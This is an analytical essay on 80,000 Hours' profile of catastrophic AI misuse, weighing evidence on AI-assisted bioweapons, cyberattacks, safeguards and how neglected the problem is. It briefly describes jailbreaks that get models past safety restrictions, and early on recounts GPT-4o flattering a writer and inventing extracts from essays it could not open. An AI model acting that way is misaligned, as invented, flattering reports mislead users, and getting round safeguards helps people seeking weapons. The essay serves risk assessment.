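# 80,000 Hours' profile on catastrophic AI misuse: judging the problem and choosing a career in it

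## What the profile says and why it separates misuse from loss of control

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Its outlook comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out where money and effort help most. Its "problem profiles" are articles that each argue that a world problem is pressing and describe how people can work on it. In June 2025 it published a profile called *Catastrophic AI misuse*, credited to "The 80,000 Hours team". The profile is about the deliberate use of advanced AI, by a state, a group or one person, to create or obtain weapons of mass destruction.

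80,000 Hours compares problems by scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few people and how little money already go to the problem) and solvability, also called tractability (how much progress extra work would bring). In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, the organisation multiplies the three to judge how pressing a problem is. Because it cares about the difference one more person would make, a vast problem that many people already work on can rank below a smaller one that hardly anyone works on. 80,000 Hours ranks engineered pandemics near the top of its list partly because they attract $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of what climate change receives.

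Misuse differs from misalignment, which has long been the organisation's main worry about AI. In a case of misuse, the model does what a user with harmful aims wants, such as giving a terrorist correct instructions for making a virus spread more easily. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The career guide gives a real example. In mid-2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for feedback on her essays. GPT-4o could not open them, but it praised them lavishly and invented extracts, then apologised and invented more. Guinzburg meant no harm, and she had neither asked for this nor wanted it. 80,000 Hours suspects that GPT-4o picked up the habit in training because the people rating its answers preferred flattery.

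Fixing misalignment would not necessarily help with misuse. A model that perfectly followed every user's wishes would have helped both Guinzburg and the terrorist. 80,000 Hours fears that misalignment in far more capable systems would lead to loss of control, because those systems might gather power until humans could no longer direct or stop them. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, draws the same distinction by defining misuse as cases where human decisions about AI lead to the catastrophe. That definition also includes reckless deployment without adequate safeguards, whereas 80,000 Hours concentrates on deliberate use.

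### How one AI problem became several

80,000 Hours has ranked "risks from artificial intelligence" as its top problem since 2016. Its June 2025 announcement, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, acknowledged that the profile under that heading was mainly about powerful AI developing goals at odds with human interests. Weapons were a minor part of it. 80,000 Hours published Hilton's version of the profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), in August 2022. Hilton wrote on the Forum that the risks could arise "accidentally", for instance if nobody solved the technical safety problems, or "deliberately", for instance if AI worsened geopolitical conflict. The example of deliberate risk was not yet a terrorist using a chatbot. According to a reader's digest, *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, the profile discussed dangerous technology after its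 long argument about power-seeking AI, among the risks that would remain even if AI did not seek power. These included bioweapons, which a single malicious person might develop using openly available models.

Two years later, *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gave misuse its own heading and listed three ways people might use advanced AI to threaten the long-term future: making bioweapons, entrenching authoritarian rule and transforming war. The organisation thought work on some of these "might be just as impactful" as work on power-seeking systems.

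In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) announced on 20 March that the organisation would shift its proactive effort to the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most tasks. It would do almost no new research on careers unrelated to AI. 80,000 Hours now dates the decision to April 2025. On its site, it explained that companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence events before laws and norms settled.

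The June revision of the problem list followed from this. 80,000 Hours explained that "more issues have come into view" as AI advanced, and it divided the subject. AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize or keep control of a country or more, got a new profile near the top of the list. Nuclear weapons moved under great power conflict. Most of what the 2024 update had called misuse was now covered elsewhere, leaving the misuse profile to cover the remaining weapons. But the boundary is still loose. In November 2026, the one-line description of misuse on 80,000 Hours' AI careers page, *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, also included totalitarian surveillance, which the profile does not discuss.

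The AGI decision had critics within the movement. In the Forum discussion of the 80,000 Hours announcement, one commenter, who worked full-time on AI, argued that central organisations "should not go all-in on a single cause". The commenter argued that putting existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential) first requires accepting longtermism, the view that helping future generations should be a key moral priority, and perhaps a version of it in which tiny chances of enormous outcomes outweigh everything else. The commenter added that about 30% of people who identify with effective altruism say they would not have joined a movement that ignored their own top cause, and that AGI arriving earlier does not by itself make it more dangerous. Chana Messinger, a new member of staff who had no part in the decision, replied that people and organisations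 should act on what they believe. Messinger conceded that the move could be a mistake if it put off part of the audience, rested on a wrong estimate of AI risk, or damaged the movement in the long run.

Other commenters disputed the point about longtermism, writing that nobody needs a theory about future generations to object to being killed by an AI system. That is true, but the objection was about whether one more person does more good working on AI than on factory farming or global health if only the near term counts. 80,000 Hours partly answers this by saying that if it cared about neither future generations nor animals, but still expected transformative AGI as soon as 2030, AI and biological risks would "plausibly" remain its top issues because of the danger to people alive today. Since that scenario sets animals aside, it leaves the comparison with factory farming open.

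A second critic in the 80,000 Hours thread wanted the AGI work moved to a separate organisation and the broad careers service kept under the old name. The critic argued that a world with AGI will still need experts on nuclear war and pandemics, whether or not those experts believe AGI is near. 80,000 Hours replied that it might still launch another site, but that its existing site had to convey how urgent it thought AI was. In June, it told readers who reject the focus altogether that its view is controversial and its strategy "a significant bet". AI progress might stall, or the risks might prove smaller than it thinks, in which case factory farming or global health could be the better choice. It encouraged these readers to examine its arguments and make their own rankings.

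### From faster science to new weapons

The profile's argument starts with AI's ability to do research. 80,000 Hours cites AI models that outscore human experts on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions that non-experts cannot answer even with Google. It also cites AlphaFold, Google's protein-folding system, which won its creators a Nobel Prize. It grants that current systems need human direction but forecasts that later ones could do research on their own, including research on AI, which would bring AGI sooner. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects such systems to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

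Science has produced cures for diseases, but also chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The bombing of Hiroshima came only twelve years after the first theory of nuclear weapons. If research accelerates, new weapons should come faster too. International law and diplomatic norms for existing weapons developed over the past century, and 80,000 Hours fears that institutions working at that pace could not keep up.

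In the last step, somebody uses the weapons or sets off a war by acquiring them. States might race each other to build them, and a war between great powers that had them would be more likely to end in extinction. An arms race can do damage before anyone deploys a weapon. The profile cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report on how deterrence can weaken merely because one state believes a rival has new nuclear capabilities. Terrorists or lone individuals might use such weapons for leverage or out of ideology. 80,000 Hours thinks rogue states and terrorists are less likely to have AI that can create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the US and China will probably control it. But outsiders might trick a model into ignoring its safety restrictions (a "jailbreak"), steal a model, or use an open-weight one, which anybody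 can download and run.

In one of the profile's two scenarios, a powerful state uses very advanced AI to invent new weapons. In the other, someone with few resources uses an ordinary model to make a weapon that experts already understand. The long argument about accelerating science mainly supports the first scenario, and the second assumes much less. Qureshi (2026) writes in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article for 80,000 Hours, that the case for worrying about misuse mostly depends on AI becoming a useful tool for designing weapons, even if it needs a lot of human oversight and is poor at other research. A reader who doubts that AGI is close can therefore still take misuse seriously.

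Qureshi's article also supplies the general case that the misuse profile mostly takes for granted. It has five steps:

1. AI could replace human labour in the most economically valuable fields.
2. That could transform society as deeply as farming or industry did.
3. The change could be very fast, above all if AI systems improve AI research itself.
4. Rapid change would bring major challenges, some of them existential.
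5. People can make progress on those challenges, but few are trying.

For misuse, the third step matters most. Qureshi argues that the danger is much greater if automated research produces powerful weapons faster than anyone can build protections against them. The evidence that institutions are slow includes the roughly 50 years between the first scientific warnings about global warming and the Paris Agreement, and governments' slow response to early warnings of COVID-19. These are fair examples, but the misuse profile opens with a more encouraging one, the norms that have helped prevent any nuclear attack since 1945. The argument depends on whether weapons or safeguards develop faster, and 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate either speed. It also acknowledges that AI could help with the safeguards, for example by detecting missile launches more reliably, which would reduce false alarms like those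 of 1983, or by making treaties easier to verify.

### Three classes of weapon and two kinds of remedy

80,000 Hours worries most about biological weapons. A pathogen copies itself and can spread unnoticed, and an engineered one could be far more infectious and lethal than anything in nature. 80,000 Hours says AI could help novices with laboratory work, and specialised design tools could help sophisticated actors alter a pathogen's genome.

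The profile makes more modest claims about cyberweapons. Even the worst cyberattack would come nowhere near causing extinction on its own, so the existential danger comes from what an attack might give the attackers access to, such as a nuclear arsenal or the information needed to build a bioweapon.

The remaining class is technologies that nobody has invented yet, and here the profile is openly speculative. Its main candidate is atomically precise manufacturing, or nanotechnology. It also cites the worry at Los Alamos in 1942 that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, and later fears that the Large Hadron Collider might produce planet-destroying particles or black holes. These examples show that physics can raise alarming possibilities, but they are odd choices for a profile on misuse because both were fears of an accident.

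The policies 80,000 Hours lists are legal liability for AI developers, licences for the most advanced systems, export controls on AI and the chips it runs on, and international agreements with inspectors modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its technical proposals include models that refuse to help with weapons, software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for suspicious activity, and access controls that limit the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users. 80,000 Hours thinks none of these measures requires halting AI development, as long as safeguards improve as quickly as capabilities.

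### Rank and gaps

As of 4 November 2026, 80,000 Hours' website listed seven "core problems" and, below them, six "emerging priorities", the last of which was catastrophic AI misuse. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours had described the emerging priorities as issues that are "currently more speculative" but could become critical as AI develops. Its examples were the moral status of digital minds, gradual disempowerment (humans slowly ceding control to AI) and "s-risks" (risks of suffering on a vast scale). It did not mention misuse. In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours ranks loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics at the top, "nearly tied".

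The same guide counts misuse among the "more obvious" AI risks, and its pandemic entry already covers bioweapons, the weapons that the misuse profile treats as most worrying. Misuse's rank therefore doesn't mean that 80,000 Hours thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are a minor or remote danger. The rank is also a weak guide for any one person's career choice. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in some ways, and it believes that a job that suits someone better can multiply their impact a hundredfold, which could easily outweigh a few places on the list.

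The profile's gaps are a bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to act on it. It gives no probability of a catastrophe from misuse. Its figures are for other risks: a 1 in 3 chance of a great power war before 2050, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 from unforeseen human-made risks. It also doesn't estimate how many people work on misuse or how much money they have, so one of the three factors in 80,000 Hours' own formula is missing. In 2022 Hilton rated AI risk as a whole on all three: roughly a 10% chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years, about 300 people working directly on the problem and $50 million spent on it in 2020, and moderate tractability. Those estimates were rough and covered much more than misuse, but they were specific enough for a reader to dispute.

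The career advice is thin too. 80,000 Hours calls the profile "medium-depth" and refers readers to just two career reviews, on AI governance and policy and on AI safety technical research. The profile does not direct readers to the site's reviews of AI security and of pandemic prevention and biosecurity, though both are relevant. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours said it did not yet have "well-developed career advice" on all the new areas.

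The latest known version of the profile was online on 8 July 2026. In early November it was still the only profile in 80,000 Hours' archive on misuse, and all seven items 80,000 Hours had added to that archive during 2026 were podcast episodes.

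## How large the danger is

80,000 Hours supports its claims about the scale of misuse with a survey, two probabilities and a virology test, which is the only one of the four that measures what an AI model can do.

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked 1,345 of their 2,778 respondents how much each of eleven scenarios worried them. Of these, 73% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI letting "dangerous groups make powerful tools", such as engineered viruses. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Grace and colleagues point out that the answers don't show whether a scenario worries people because it seems likely or because it would be terrible. Deepfakes and other false information worried even more respondents (86%), so a high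 figure needn't mean that people expect mass deaths. Machine learning researchers also have no special knowledge of how hard it is to make a virus. The survey is good evidence that the worry is common in the field, but not of how big the risk is.

Toby Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks and the 1 in 3 for a great power war are not estimates of AI misuse. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord separately put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30, which is closer to the subject but includes accidents and attacks that don't involve AI. The war figure could be one input to an estimate of misuse. That estimate would also need the chance that AI yields new weapons of mass destruction by 2050 and the chance that a state at war would use them, and 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate either.

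### From a virology test to a laboratory

The biological case has better evidence. 80,000 Hours points out that several AI models beat human virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and takes this as a sign that the models could help novices with dangerous experiments. The test asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Virologists answered questions in their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could consult anything except AI and colleagues. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that they averaged 22.1%, while the best model scored 43.8%. That model, OpenAI's o3, outscored 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

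The scores look low because an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement among the four to ten listed. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get about 22% of such questions right, and someone who is correct 85% of the time would get about 44%. The gap between the virologists and o3 is real, but narrower than the doubled score suggests.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand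 in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

That difference is far too small to mean anything, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly strong evidence that the models of that time didn't give novices a large benefit, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

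Models that outscored virologists helped beginners so little partly because experts wrote the test questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Laboratory work also takes hands-on skill, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The benefit was much larger on purely computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Even on these tasks, the models often did better alone than when novices used them.

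Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have improved since, people are getting better at using them, and machines can take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of multi-step tasks that combine biology and programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts, and one wrote a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. But Hong and colleagues' trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. One of the people who ran the trial writes in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects, and wants them repeated about every six months. The essay also calls for new kinds of trial to test how much AI helps experts, who can spot a bad answer and already have the manual skills.

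### Reported cases and company thresholds

Some skilled people are already asking AI for help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Kaelber's *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) reports that in five cases, users sought such help and hid which country they were in. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina adds in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that one case may have involved a state or military research group. Anthropic banned the accounts.

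Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to vaccines. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes the users as scientists and says that the company erred on the side of caution. The cases show that people doing this kind of research use AI for it and sometimes hide where they are, but not that anyone was building a weapon. Because Anthropic picked the most notable examples, the cases also don't show how often this happens.

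Anthropic also sorts its models by two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It had called the same judgment about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic again concluded in November that its newest model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

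These are a company's verdicts on its own products, and MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence, noted that they depend on evaluations that take a lot of human work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons since the previous report, so older and newer verdicts may not be comparable. Still, the company has a commercial interest in finding its models safe to sell, which makes its admission about well-resourced attackers more credible. That admission also covers a group that the Hong trial left out.

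### Forecasts of an epidemic

The closest thing to a probability comes from a 2025 study summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025.

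A second survey suggests that the experts' real estimate is now lower than 1.5%. Some months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters, virologists and biosecurity experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The median was still 0.3%, even under a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks costing $1 trillion. Respondents had expected 27% of the AI group in the Hong trial to complete the core tasks. When those who took a follow-up survey learned that only 5% had, their median fell to 0.2%.

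Test scores therefore seem to be a poor reason to raise the alarm, and laboratory results seem to be a better one. When respondents were asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful, they raised their median estimate to 0.7%. Their answers varied widely, though, with the middle half in the first round running from 0.005% to 1%. "Human-caused" also includes laboratory accidents, so the share due to deliberate misuse must be smaller than the totals.

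The forecasts about safeguards are more encouraging. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models stayed proprietary and resisted jailbreaks, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On those figures, safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But the experts had to assume that the measures were in place, and each measure depends on companies or governments that may not cooperate.

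### From an epidemic to extinction

An epidemic of 100,000 deaths would be a disaster, but a small one by the profile's standards. If every epidemic in the forecasts were that size, raising the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% would add 1,200 expected deaths a year. Misuse belongs on a list of existential risks only if some attacks could be vastly worse.

In *Exaggerating the risks*, a series on the blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that pandemics can kill enormous numbers of people but sees little evidence that one could end humanity. The pathogen would have to reach almost everyone, including isolated communities, kill nearly everyone it reached and defeat every attempt to contain it. Whoever released it would also have to want or accept human extinction, and very few groups ever have. Thorstad thinks estimates like Ord's are backed by far too little evidence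 for such a strong claim.

Biology gives this some support. Portside's article explains that viruses tend to be very lethal or very contagious, but not both, since a virus that quickly kills its host has less chance to spread. Ebola can kill up to 90% of the people it infects but needs close contact to spread, while measles spreads more easily than any other virus but kills a far smaller share of the people it infects. Jetelina thinks an engineer could get around this trade-off, but only with great difficulty.

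The best reply is that Thorstad's conditions describe today's pathogens and methods, while 80,000 Hours is worried about what might exist after decades' worth of progress in biology is made in a few years. Natural selection favours viruses that spread, but a designer could select for other traits. Scientists already worry about "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which Chan and colleagues say might evade immune systems. Extinction could also happen without anyone intending it, for example if a state built a weapon to deter its rivals and then lost control of it in a war.

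This reply shows that extinction is possible, but not that it is likely. It also makes the case depend on the forecast of accelerated science, and a reader who doubts that forecast has good reason to side with Thorstad on extinction. That reader could still think AI-assisted epidemics are worth preventing to protect people alive now, though work on misuse would then have to compete with global health work on lives saved.

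### Cyberweapons and weapons nobody has invented

The evidence that AI makes attackers more capable is stronger for cyberweapons than for biology, because it comes from real attacks. Anthropic describes criminals and an activist who each sustained campaigns against several victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators. A group that Anthropic links to Russian intelligence used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security software detected it. Cyberattackers also face no physical step like the laboratory work that holds back people trying to make biological weapons.

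The harm in these cases was espionage, theft and extortion, which fits 80,000 Hours' view that cyberattacks threaten humanity only by giving access to something worse. The Russian group did steal a complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent days taking it apart. That is a small example of the route 80,000 Hours has in mind, with a conventional weapon in place of a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal. It makes the theft of more dangerous weapons research easy to believe, but it is no evidence that a cyberattack could set off a nuclear launch, which would be a much longer step.

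The case for worrying about weapons that haven't been invented is weaker still. 80,000 Hours calls atomically precise manufacturing (building things molecule by molecule) "scientifically plausible", but chemists have disputed this for decades. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine could not place atoms one at a time, because its "fingers" would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made the idea famous, replied that such machines would guide reactive molecules into place, and that the ribosomes in living cells already build proteins in a comparable way. Ribosomes are good evidence that molecular machines are possible, but they don't show that anyone could build the fast, general-purpose factories that would make the technology a weapon. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded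 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do.

AI might settle the question sooner. The profile's evidence of AI's scientific ability, GPQA Diamond scores and AlphaFold, is now out of date. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had reported that its latest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. In biology, Chan and colleagues describe a Claude model that designed new proteins on its own, and the proteins worked in laboratory tests. Researchers have also used AI to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses were viable. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, but the evidence for the profile's first premise, that AI can speed up science, is much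 stronger than it was in 2025.

### Who could get hold of it

Research on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from AI, mostly fits the profile's view that new weapons are more likely to come from powerful states than from terrorists. Chan and colleagues argue that lone attackers would gain information and advice but still lack skill and equipment. A state gains less in relative terms because it already has experts, but its laboratories and specialist staff could make even a small improvement matter more.

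Jailbreaks, one of the exceptions that 80,000 Hours names, were hardly necessary in 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, despite the safeguards. Anthropic now sells its best model to the public only with strong biological safeguards, and reserves the version without them for vetted organisations. Such controls do not prevent misuse of a stolen model, or of one that its developer gives away.

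The biggest change has been in open-weight models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.1% for human experts. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models. The 2025 scores included questions with images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but o3's lead over virologists made news in early 2025, and an open-weight model now has a lead at least as large. Nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. Its release also undermines the most hopeful forecast, in which leading models stayed proprietary.

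The Hong trial gives some reassurance here, because its participants used models without safety classifiers, much as someone with a modified open-weight model would, and gained little. It gives no such reassurance about trained biologists, who may also care more about specialised design tools than about chatbots. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Kaelber, who engineers viruses with AI, thinks such tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but not invent new ones. Kaelber rejects the fear of a civilisation-ending supervirus made by AI, but also thinks some fellow biologists are too dismissive. On this view, the priority is defence against pandemics of known viruses, and an attacker would still need supplies that AI cannot provide.

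## How neglected misuse is and whether it is a separate problem

How neglected misuse is depends on which work counts as addressing it. Training a model to refuse questions about making viruses clearly counts. But a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA would have reason to do so even if AI did not exist, and an engineer who protects a model from theft may worry just as much about the model escaping on its own.

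80,000 Hours gives no estimate of how many people work on preventing AI misuse. A reader of co-founder Benjamin Todd's newsletter asked for numbers broken down by misalignment, misuse and other risks. Todd replied that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) but had not published them. He was "pretty confident" that thousands of people worked on misalignment and added that many other key risks got less attention, but did not say whether misuse was one of them.

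### Counting people

The published figures cover fields that are wider or narrower than misuse. Qureshi cites a 2025 analysis that counted 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, but thinks this could be too low because the analysis covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AGI. For comparison, one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. In its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours says that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on preventing AI-enabled concentration of power. It also tells readers that they could be among the first 10,000 people helping with the transition to advanced AI if they switched careers.

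80,000 Hours has in effect used one count for two different fields. The 1,000 comes from the same 2025 analysis that Qureshi cites for existential risks from AI as a whole. That analysis counted about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff, including some who study jailbreaks, which matter mainly for misuse. Subtracting the 1,000 from the few thousand is therefore not a sound way to estimate how many people work on misuse.

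The closest thing to a count of people working on misuse is in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* by Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against existential risks, the equivalent of 40 to 60 working full-time. Chaver puts the number working on controlling who can use dangerous capabilities at only 2 to 10. This work includes identity checks, licences, and mechanisms built into chips that would restrict stolen and open-weight models. Chaver calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and thinks it probably missed research that isn't public. It also leaves out DNA screening and most of the policy work that the misuse profile recommends.

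Counting company staff could make the total many times larger. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how many people at the leading AI companies work on safety. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, the total was about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 analysis had found 25. OpenAI may have hired more people in between, but the gap is so large that it probably reflects different definitions of safety work. If even half of the 373 worked on preventing misuse, they would outnumber Chaver's 2 to 10 by at least 18 to one.

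### Counting money

The career guide has no figure for spending on misuse either, but its comparison of pandemics with climate change shows how much such ratios depend on which spending is counted. 80,000 Hours puts all climate finance at $1.6 trillion a year and spending on preventing worst-case pandemics at under $10 billion, a ratio of at least 160. Counting only the $1 billion or so that philanthropists give to pandemic prevention raises the ratio to about 1,600, but that is misleading because it compares climate money from every source with pandemic money from donors alone. Philanthropists give $6–10 billion to climate work, so among donors the ratio is only 6 to 10.

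Other figures in the guide and its notes stretch the range further:

| Climate money counted | Pandemic money counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, $6–10 billion | Philanthropy, $1 billion | 6–10 |
| Government and grant funding, $100 billion | Worst-case pandemics, $10 billion | 10 |
| All finance, $1.6 trillion | All work on disease outbreaks, $130 billion | 12 |
| All finance, $1.6 trillion | Worst-case pandemics, under $10 billion | Over 160 |
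| All finance, $1.6 trillion | Philanthropy, $1 billion | 1,600 |
| All finance, $1.6 trillion | The best-targeted work, under $100 million | Over 16,000 |

80,000 Hours concludes that pandemics are at least five times as neglected as climate change, and every row supports that. A more precise comparison requires judging how relevant the spending is. Most of the $130 billion pays for work, such as vaccines for known diseases, that 80,000 Hours thinks would not help against a new engineered virus. The biosecurity expert Greg Lewis weighted the spending by relevance and arrived at $1–10 billion.

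The right weights for misuse depend on the threat. If the main danger is altered versions of known viruses, as Kaelber thinks, vaccines for those viruses deserve more weight than 80,000 Hours gives them, and the problem is less neglected. Someone who cares only about extinction would keep the lower weights.

A wide definition would also include the intelligence agencies, police forces and arms inspectors who already try to keep people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They surely outnumber the few thousand people in Qureshi's estimate. 80,000 Hours multiplies scale by neglectedness, so the definition has to stay the same throughout the calculation. A reader who took the scale from all bioweapon attacks but the headcount from Chaver's 2 to 10 people would leave out nearly everyone working to prevent those attacks, and misuse would look far more pressing than it is.

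### Who already has a reason to prevent misuse

Companies and governments already want to prevent misuse, so it may need idealistic newcomers less than misalignment does. A company whose model helped start an epidemic would face lawsuits and new regulation, and no government wants terrorists to have a virus. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, agrees that leading AI companies have some incentive to prevent misuse. Chaver found that defence against AI-enabled hacking had the most mainstream attention and money, with 150 to 200 people working to secure critical infrastructure, but thinks that hardly anyone outside the AI safety community will work on securing computer systems against rogue AI.

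But a company would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe, while it keeps the profits from releasing a model early. Qureshi makes this point about AI risks in general, and adds that elections give politicians little time for long-term dangers. IFP also thinks industry has too little incentive to address some risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team says that protecting models from the most capable states is difficult partly because of an "incentive problem". The speaker still considers protecting models one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because, unlike alignment, it doesn't require venturing into the unknown.

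Governments have mixed motives too. They want to stop terrorists, but a state has little reason to obstruct its own weapons programme.

Companies also have commercial reasons to work on misalignment. Customers don't want a model that invents extracts from their essays, as GPT-4o did with Guinzburg's, so companies have good reason to fix failures that customers notice. They have less reason to look for failures that might appear only in far more capable systems. Misuse is similar, because blocking an obvious request for a weapon recipe costs little and protects a company's reputation, while keeping out a state's best hackers is expensive and earns little praise. Chaver's counts fit this pattern, with 2 to 10 people working on controlling access and only 1 to 5 on detecting and responding to AI systems that run without authorisation. The evidence suggests that parts of both problems are neglected,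 and it gives little support to a general claim that misuse is less neglected than misalignment.

### Overlaps with other problems

The case for treating misuse as a separate problem is mainly practical. Misuse has a human culprit with a motive, so criminal law and deterrence can help, but neither would obviously affect a misaligned AI system. People could also still misuse AI if alignment were solved.

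However, misuse overlaps heavily with engineered pandemics, great power conflict and extreme power concentration, which 80,000 Hours lists as separate problems. Bioweapons also belong under engineered pandemics. States racing each other to build new weapons belong under great power conflict, and a dictator who used such weapons to seize control would belong under power concentration. The rest of misuse is cyberweapons, which matter mainly as a route to other weapons, and weapons nobody has invented yet. The career guide names regulating the uninvented weapons as a neglected challenge in its own right.

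80,000 Hours merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict because nuclear risks are a major part of the worst war scenarios. By the same reasoning, it could move AI-assisted bioweapons under engineered pandemics. The organisation also said that AI-enabled power grabs might not be a big additional problem if people dealt adequately with the other issues on its list. This applies at least as well to misuse, because good pandemic defences, stable relations between the great powers and secure AI companies would remove much of the danger that the profile describes.

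Other organisations draw the boundary differently. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, includes both lasting totalitarianism and terrorists' "superweapons" in its analysis of misuse. Any of these divisions can work for organising a website, but a reader who adds the danger from misuse to the danger from engineered pandemics would count some of the same deaths twice.

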